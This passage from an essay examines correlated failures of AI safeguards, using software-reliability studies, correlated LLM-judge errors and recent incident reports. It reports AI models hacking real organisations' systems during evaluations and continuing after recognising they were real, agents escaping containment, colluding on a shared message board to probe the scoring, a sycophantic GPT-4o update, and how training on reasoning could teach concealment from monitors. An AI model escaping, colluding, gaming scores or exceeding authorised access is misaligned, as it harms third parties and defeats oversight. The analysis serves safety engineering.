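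Compression adds another stage. *Q-resafe* (2025) tested fine-tuning together with quantization, using training data that ranged from ordinary conversations to explicitly harmful examples. It found that starting from a well-aligned model did not prevent the loss of safety, and proposed a way to repair the compressed model. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the compression step to restore safety lost in fine-tuning. The resulting model is safer than the fine-tuned model alone, so it would also be wrong to assume that damage always accumulates.

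Model merging averages the parameters of two models. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged two instruction-trained models with the base models they came from, in proportions from 10% to 90%. Safety scores on a test of toxic language fell to around the base models' level, while scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that any such merge must be at least as safe as the base model. Its measurements are roughly consistent with that, but the argument depends on the assumption that mixing parameters produces behaviour between that of the two originals. The experiments on editing and compression give little reason to accept that assumption without testing it.

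Merging can also repair a model, as in *SafeMERGE* (2025), which merges only selected layers of a fine-tuned model. The same paper tested a simpler remedy, adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data. For a Llama-2 model trained on medical questions, increasing the safety examples from 100 to 2,500 cut the harmfulness score on one test from 26.0 to 12.2 without reducing accuracy on the medical questions.

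### Agent updates that are safe alone

The experiment closest to the definition of a compound failure concerns agents that update themselves. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied changes to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools while the underlying model stayed fixed. For example, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and another adds a bank account that the group can access. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

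For each pair of updates, the study ran the agent with neither update, with each alone, and with both, as in a factorial trial. It kept only pairs for which the agent was safe in the first three conditions and each update left it as useful as before. Any harm with both updates therefore came entirely from their interaction.

| Benchmark | Pairs safe separately | Unsafe together | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
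| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

Nobody designed these updates to cause harm. The rate is lowest on the benchmark with the broadest mix of tasks, where the updates in many pairs may have been largely unrelated. The middle row is based on only 11 pairs. There were also 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together although every smaller combination was safe. A monitor that checked only potentially dangerous combinations, when the agent was about to act on them, reduced the failure rate to 1.27% or less.

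### Data cascades

Flaws in data can take much longer to appear. Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States for their 2021 study, *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. The practitioners worked in high-stakes fields such as health and agriculture. The study defined a data cascade as a chain of harmful effects that starts with a data problem. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45% two or more in a single project. Some cascades began with small changes in equipment or surroundings, such as dust on a camera lens, and took two or three years to surface, usually after deployment.

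The 92% is a share of the people interviewed, so a team can't use it to estimate how likely its next project is to fail. But the delay explains why a limit on data errors is hard to apply to later stages. Dusty images may ruin one model and do no harm to another, and the data team has to set its limit before anyone knows which will happen. The silent data errors that Shome and colleagues heard about in Europe followed a similar pattern.

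### Which properties carry over

A limit on one part carries over to the whole pipeline if it holds regardless of what the other parts do and if everyone measures the same thing. Few properties meet both conditions.

| How the property behaves | Examples |
|---|---|
| Carries over directly | Fair selection followed by fair scoring that ignores who else was selected; the safety of simple message-passing systems with suitable gateways |
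| Carries over with an accounting rule | Differential privacy and the probabilities of listed failures, which add; selection ratios among the same people, which multiply |
| Has no general rule | Fairness when scores depend on the rest of the group; the absence of a dangerous capability; refusals, edits and unlearning after a model changes again |

Error budgets therefore work for the middle row, where a team can divide a total among its stages and trust the sum or product. For the last row, tightening the limit on each part doesn't guarantee a limit on the whole, because both parts can have a measured flaw of zero and still fail together. A team that compresses or fine-tunes a model has to measure the model's refusals again afterwards, however good the earlier result was.

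## Do safeguards fail independently?

A team that multiplies the miss rates of its safeguards is also judging the whole from measurements of its parts, and the result holds only if the safeguards fail independently. Researchers tested that assumption on ordinary software decades before anyone built an AI monitor.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. The system runs every version and takes the majority answer, so one team's mistake should do no harm. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) directly tested whether such versions fail independently.

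Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from that of a trusted reference version.

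The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. From the separate failure rates, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more programs should fail on the same input if failures were independent:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

If the 27 programs failed independently, we would expect more than one to fail on about 126 inputs in a million, given their individual failure rates. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many and roughly 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

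About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. A shared teacher can't explain the pattern, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all involved programs from both universities.

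Some inputs are simply harder than others, and that is enough to make separate programs fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, trace this explanation to Eckhardt and Lee and, later, Littlewood and Miller. If d is the chance that a program fails on a given input, and two programs are equally likely to fail on each input, then

P(both fail) = average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

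Multiplying two programs' failure rates underestimates how often both fail if some inputs are harder than others, even when neither programmer influenced the other. Suppose each program has a 50% chance of failing on each of the hardest 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Each fails on 0.5% of inputs on average, so independence predicts that both fail on 0.0025%. They actually both fail on 0.25%, a hundred times as many.

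The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed the work. They concluded that the benefit of multiple versions may be smaller than the theory of independent failures predicts, but did not claim that multiple versions are useless.

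*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. It gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a run of a million inputs, two or more of those 48 programs failed on the same input 429 times. About 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

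Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. The specification required programs to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Among 146 pairs of programs in different languages for which the researchers could calculate a correlation, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

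Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. But one unusually bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and the other members of a group could usually outvote it. Voting removed the unusual mistakes but barely reduced failures from the mistake that many programs shared. At the 95th percentile, groups still failed 419 times, compared with 429 for single programs, and the worst group also failed 419 times.

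### Shared errors among language models

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another, so it matters whether different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

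Random choice is a low standard because question writers include tempting wrong answers that people fall for too. Forecasting allows a comparison with people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the result.

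Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A company that upgrades both its product and its monitor may therefore improve both while making their errors more alike.

Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula that shows what this can cost. If two reviewers miss a flaw with probabilities p and q, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

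P(both miss) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Suppose, as an invented example, that the two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws and their misses have a correlation of 0.2. Then 7.2% of flaws get past both. After an upgrade, each reviewer misses only 10%, but the correlation rises to 0.6, so 6.4% of flaws still get past both. If their misses were independent, that share would have fallen from 4% to 1%. A company that measured the reviewers separately would see each error rate halve and could easily expect a much larger gain than it got.

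Shared errors also distort the scores that gates use. Kim and colleagues tested what happens when one model marks another's answers. The judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, so it overrates models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company. A model could then pass a gate partly because its judge makes the same errors.

### What a panel of AI reviewers is worth

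Teams often try to solve this by asking several models and taking a vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information such a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts a panel of k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

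effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli found a correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. If further judges had the same average correlation, no number of them would be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. If the judges had the same individual error rates but erred independently, the panel would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

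People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli found that item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with a finer measure. Two other sets of 1,000 items gave similar numbers of effective judges, and the best single judge beat the panel on both.

Other panels have done somewhat better. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each of its members. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes.

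The two studies differ on whether it helps to choose members from different model families. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, which favours mixing them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a similar advantage for mixing on one dataset and a slight disadvantage on another. Using models from different companies is a sensible first step, but a team can't assume that their errors will be independent.

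The voting rule also matters. If one correct judge were enough to catch a problem, Kohli's panel would miss only the 51 items (5.1%) that all nine judges got wrong, compared with 28% for its best judge alone. But if the judges' errors were independent, the miss rate would be below 0.1%. A rule that lets any one judge stop a release would also stop many good releases.

### The Anthropic evaluation incidents

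Safeguards can also fail together because the people who set them up relied on the same assumption. Anthropic disclosed such a case on July 30, 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The company had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six, a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Four of those runs affected the same organisation, and the other two each affected a different one.

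The evaluations were hacking exercises in which a model tried to retrieve secret information from another computer on a simulated network. An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environment. Anthropic told the models that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment did have internet access, and neither company knew.

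Several other choices depended on the environment being closed.

| Choice | Why it seemed acceptable in a closed environment | What it meant with an open connection |
|---|---|---|
| Leave off the filters and monitoring used for released models, to measure full capability | Only fictional targets could suffer | Nothing blocked attacks on real ones |
| Tell the model that it has no internet access | The statement would be true | The model had a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise |
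| Set no limits on where to look for the secret | Every computer within reach would belong to the exercise | Real organisations' computers were within reach |
| Run the tests without live monitoring | Any problem could wait for a later review | Incidents from as early as April came to light in late July |

Each choice has a reasonable justification. A filter that blocks hacking would prevent the company from learning how well a model can hack, and a realistic exercise has to leave the model some freedom. But all these justifications depend on the same connection being closed.

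Suppose an environment's connection is accidentally left open in one evaluation out of 1,000, and three other safeguards each fail one time in ten. If all four fail independently, they fail together once in a million evaluations. But if the other three are missing or useless whenever the connection is open, harm becomes possible once in 1,000 evaluations. Assuming independence would then underestimate how often harm is possible by a factor of 1,000, because the closed connection was in effect the only safeguard.

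Anthropic came to much the same conclusion a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, writing that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

The one remaining protection was the models' safety training. The false statement about internet access weakened it, since a model that believes its targets are fictional has less reason to hold back. But the false statement does not fully explain what happened, because in all four runs against the first organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. Only the third model, an internal research version, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

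Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By August it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It mentioned a separate UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. A closed connection would have prevented the July incidents, but the models' behaviour was a separate flaw.

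The missing live monitoring mattered because harmful runs were rare, with six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. A random sample would have needed about 55,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six. In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, praised the company's review but said the apparent lack of real-time monitoring was concerning.

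### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Anthropic began its review because OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident on July 21. During internal evaluations that month, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI describes the causes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report.

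The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of these may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its customers get, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to look for a way around the task.

Each agent was supposed to work alone, but they all had access to an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used it as a message board. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there.

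Three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that started looking for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. They mistakenly believed that OpenAI's scoring would reject answers obtained by cheating, and the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

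Separate environments may not fail independently if they share a service. If 10,000 isolated agents each have a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, on average one gets out. But if the agents can leave messages for each other on a shared service, one agent's discovery may be enough to let all 10,000 out.

The same service also connected two stages of the pipeline. Agents had begun using it as a message board during training in May, and OpenAI trained the research model behind the attack while the board existed. Training rewarded some models for working around broken tasks, and the ExploitGym evaluation then gave them tasks that had no proper solution.

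OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July 5 alert do not learn how significant this is |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reports unusual network activity | Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
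| July 5 | An alert follows the failure of the shared service | Staff take the service offline, revoke credentials and rebuild it, and evaluations resume on July 7 |
| July 19 | A tool reports unusual use of credentials | OpenAI starts to stop the evaluation and links it to Hugging Face on July 20 |

The attack on Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13. The monitoring tools had therefore partly worked two weeks earlier, but the people who responded did not permanently stop the evaluation.

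A person who can dismiss an alarm isn't an extra layer of protection in the usual sense. If a monitor misses 10% of problems and a reviewer wrongly dismisses 10% of its correct alarms, the two together miss

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

or 19%. Adding the reviewer reduces false alarms but nearly doubles the miss rate. Anthropic reports a similar weakness in its checks on training environments, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false positives.

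OpenAI concludes in its technical report that no single control is fully reliable and that companies need overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and limit attacks. It also warns that agents can combine weaknesses that look minor on their own. Its new rules require staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Even that delay allows time for damage, since Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder, an average of almost 150 every half hour.

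### Training errors that weaken monitoring

A flaw in training can also weaken the check that is supposed to find it. Suppose developers want to discourage a model from taking forbidden shortcuts, but they accidentally penalize the reasoning it writes before it answers. The model then learns to mention its shortcuts less often.

In an invented example, the model takes 1,000 shortcuts before the error and 1,000 after it, but mentions 900 in its written reasoning before the error and only 600 after. A monitor that relied only on that reasoning would miss 10% of the shortcuts before the error and 40% after it.

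A team that tracked how often its monitor raised an alarm would see alarms fall by a third and might take this for an improvement. This is a form of masking. Adding monitors would not necessarily help, because monitors that read the same reasoning would all miss a shortcut that the model left out of it, even if they came from different model families.

Anthropic made a related mistake when it accidentally trained on its models' written reasoning in some training runs. The company tries to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide what it is really thinking. It traced the problem to several misconfigurations, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system.

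### Would production safeguards have stopped the incidents?

Both companies point out that the evaluations ran without the safeguards used in their released products. Anthropic writes that those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. OpenAI tested its own safeguards afterward. With the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

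This is a fair reply to anyone who takes the incidents as proof that the companies' full set of safeguards fails together. Most of the safeguards were switched off in July, so the incidents did not test the full set. The retrospective results also give some reason to think that the disabled safeguards would have helped a great deal.

The replays are weaker evidence that the safeguards would have been enough. OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour in its records, and its claim about an early alert concerns the system it had in August. Replaying old transcripts can't show what an agent would have done after a safeguard blocked its first attempt, and these agents were notable for trying again. An alert also doesn't necessarily stop an agent, as the warnings in June and July showed.

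A hundredfold reduction may also be too small. As a crude estimate, it would cut the 700 agents that joined the attack to seven, and if agents can share discoveries, one may be enough. Monitoring written reasoning also depends on training. OpenAI's models were very open in their reasoning about their attempts to deceive the scoring system, which made them easier to catch. Training that accidentally penalised this openness could make them harder to catch, even if the monitor stayed the same.

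Outside reviewers have not settled whether safeguards fail independently. Greenblatt, one of three investigators, notes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation. The claims therefore rest on the companies' own tests and statements.

The reply also doesn't solve the original problem, because safeguards that work well in ordinary products don't help where companies switch them off. Companies have to do this to measure what a model can do, so every such test relies more heavily on containment. In August, Anthropic said that outside partners with access to Mythos 5 were also using it without its cyber safeguards, and that it was preparing rules for them like those for evaluators.

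### How to measure joint failure

A team that compares two safeguards needs to know how often the second misses what the first has missed. Suppose a filter and a monitor are tested on the same 1,000 harmful requests, and each misses 100. If their misses were independent, about 10 requests would get past both. With a correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli found among AI judges, about 45 do, so the monitor misses about 45% of the requests that get past the filter.

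The comparison should also cover repeated runs, because a language model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times, then pairs every answer from one model with every answer from the other. It measures how often both models give the same wrong answer among pairs with at least one wrong answer. Unlike the leaderboard figures from Kim and colleagues, this measure falls when one model is right where the other fails, which is when checking with a second model helps.

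Checking how different programs look is a poor substitute for testing whether they fail on the same inputs. Coding agents, for example, made the same geometrical mistake in Pascal, Python and Rust. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) observes that studies of AI-written programs usually measure whether the code is correct or how different it looks. Neither measure shows whether the programs fail together.

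Experiments can disprove independence much more easily than they can confirm it. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no practical experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs, and that the theoretical arguments are also too weak to justify it.

Random test cases may also never expose a shared assumption. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose listing the components that an AI system and its auditor share, such as the underlying model, training data, tools and hosting. Such a list would have drawn attention to OpenAI's shared package service. It probably wouldn't have revealed Anthropic's problem, because the belief that a connection is closed isn't a component.

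A team can test a belief like that by deliberately making it false. It could connect the test environment to a harmless decoy without telling the model or the monitors, then count how many safeguards react. Anthropic now asks its partners to do something similar. Before an evaluation, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally with a second closed environment around the first. They should also monitor every run live and tell the model what it must not do instead of what it supposedly can't do, because an instruction not to use the internet still applies if someone has left the connection open.

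## Is testing the assembled system enough?

Testing the finished system can catch problems like these, though it can miss some. Testing the compressed model would show whether it still refuses harmful requests, and testing with both updates installed would show whether Bob can reach the bank account. Testers don't need to know in advance how the parts interact, because they measure the combined effect directly. OpenAI and Anthropic both test assembled systems before release, but both have released faulty updates that passed.

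### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including better use of feedback and memory and more recent data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

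Suppose the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one, and the primary signal scores the frank answer 3 points higher. Two changes each favour the flattering answer by 2 points. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores 1 point higher, so training reinforces it. With both, the flattering answer scores 1 point higher, and training reinforces that instead. The model's behaviour flips even though the two effects on the score simply add.

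*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the update got through testing. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test on a small share of users, who preferred one version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said this version felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

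None of the checks required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

The A/B test also shared a weakness with the training. OpenAI judged such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal came from the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would tend to do well in both training and testing, so adding more users to the test would not have fixed the problem.

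The company's decision to overrule its testers is understandable. Lambert, an AI researcher, estimates in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release and that nearly all of them looked good. Odd behaviour is also common in new models and hard to pin down. Lambert criticises OpenAI for making its training more complex faster than it expanded the tests to match.

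Users complained at once. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and the next day began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI calls its account of the combined cause an "early assessment" and gives no measurements of sycophancy for each change alone. Good results from the individual tests are weak evidence about sycophancy if those tests didn't measure it either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations users liked. If that change alone would have caused the problem, the failure came from one bad change that passed an inadequate test, and the other changes may have mattered little. OpenAI could settle the question by training versions with and without each change and measuring how sycophantic they are.

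### Claude Code in March and April 2026

A year later, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained for weeks that its work had got worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the default reasoning effort from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
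| Clear old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper resumption | A bug kept clearing reasoning for the rest of the session |
| Limit the length of the model's messages | April 16 to April 20 | Less wordy answers | Scores on one evaluation fell by 3% |

Anthropic made the first change as a deliberate trade-off, after its tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company later decided that this was the wrong choice, but the tests had given it roughly the right information.

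The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but an error made it clear the reasoning on every later turn too. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so users saw it forget things and repeat itself. The repeated clearing also stopped the system from reusing stored text, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

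The bug got past human and automated code reviews, tests of individual functions, tests of the complete program and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Staff therefore missed it even when they tested public builds. A separate internal experiment also made it harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

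The third change was an instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time (an ablation) and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation then showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

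### Which changes interacted?

The dates of the three changes in the Claude Code episode don't fit very well with the idea that acceptable changes combined to produce a bad product. The first two overlapped for only 12 days. The third began six days after Anthropic had fixed the second, so those two could have overlapped only for users who had not updated their software. Anthropic doesn't report that any of the three made another worse.

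Each of the three changes affected different users on a different schedule, so the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline and were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Stella Laurenzo, an outside programmer, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* points out that these symptoms match the three causes, although Anthropic's account doesn't verify everything in her analysis.

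The display change interacted with the caching bug by masking it. Anthropic also says that the length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other instruction changes, but it doesn't name those changes or say how much they contributed.

Three bugs in the systems that run Claude are clearer examples. They lowered the quality of its answers in August and early September 2025, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). The first bug sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong kind of server. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. If the change would have misdirected no requests without the bug, the interaction between the two added 16 − 0.8 = 15.2 percentage points in that hour.

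Another bug was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. A workaround from December 2024 had been accidentally hiding it. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the problem it was meant to address, and the compiler bug began to affect Claude's choice of words. A reviewer who looked only at the removal would have thought it was a sensible cleanup of old code.

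### Why the tests passed

A test of the whole system includes every part, but it measures only the outcomes chosen for scoring. OpenAI ran the sycophantic model through all its checks and learned nothing conclusive about sycophancy. Anthropic's 2025 evaluations also missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can succeed even if the user saw the model make an odd error.

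The tested system may also differ from the public one. Many Anthropic employees used a version of Claude Code meant for trying out new features. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a similar problem at OpenAI with its coding agent, Codex. After users complained, the company moved all its staff to the same setup as its customers. It also removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) and planned to remove 80 more.

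The Codex team found several small problems and no single large cause. The problems included older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence. The language bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions, and the product's main metrics had shown no immediate sign of trouble.

### How many cases it takes to see a small decline

Suppose the old version of an agent completes 70% of tasks and the new version completes 67%. If a team tests each version on a separate random set of tasks, the number it needs per version is approximately

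n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the decline if it is real. For this example,

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.22) / 0.03² ≈ 3,750

so the team needs about 3,750 tasks for each version. With 500 each, it would have only about a 17% chance of detecting the decline and would miss it about five times in six. Anthropic did not publish the size of its tests, so this may or may not be why it missed the 3% drop.

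The team needs fewer tasks if it gives both versions the same ones. If their results differ on 10% of tasks, with 6.5% getting worse and 3.5% getting better, about 870 tasks are enough. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of calculation to check whether an evaluation can answer the question. Much published testing would probably benefit from it. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of language models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

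More evaluations also mean more false alarms. A team that runs 20 evaluations at the 5% significance level should expect one to show a difference even if nothing has changed. The 3% drop appeared in two models, so it is less likely to be due to chance than a drop in one evaluation of one model, which would be weak evidence.

Averaging across all sessions can also hide a large decline in a few of them. Suppose a bug affects only the 5% of sessions that have been idle, and lowers their success rate from 70% to 40%. The overall rate falls by just 1.5 points, and by the formula above, the team would need about 15,000 sessions per version to detect it. If the team tested only idle sessions, about 40 per version would be enough. The engineers who changed how Claude Code handled idle sessions knew which sessions to test, so a small test of those sessions could have been more useful than a much larger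 general test.

A problem can be concentrated in a small share of a system's responses, as one harmless quirk shows. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this mainly to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these were nearly 80 times as common in Nerdy's responses as in the rest. A random sample of 1,000 responses would contain only about 25 from Nerdy.

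### Baseline creep

Comparing each new version only with the one before it can also hide a decline. Suppose a team accepts any update that loses at most one point on a test. Ten updates that each lose one point would all pass, but the score would fall from 80 to 70. If the team compared each version with the original instead, the second update would fail.

Medical researchers call this biocreep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than the standard treatment by no more than a set margin. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior drug can become the comparison for the next trial, and how this can repeat over several generations. One remedy is to set the margin partly from the trials that compared the original drug with a placebo, as *A victim of its own progress* recommends for migraine drugs.

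Enforcing a strict margin takes many test tasks. Even if two versions of an agent both complete 70% of tasks, a team needs to run each on about 33,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that the new one is at most one percentage point worse. This assumes the usual standard for such trials, which is a 2.5% risk of wrongly accepting a version that is a full point worse. Drug companies face the same pressure, and *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* notes that they may choose wide margins to avoid the cost of huge trials.

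In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the problem for software that diagnoses patients. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. They counted an update as acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than 5 percentage points.

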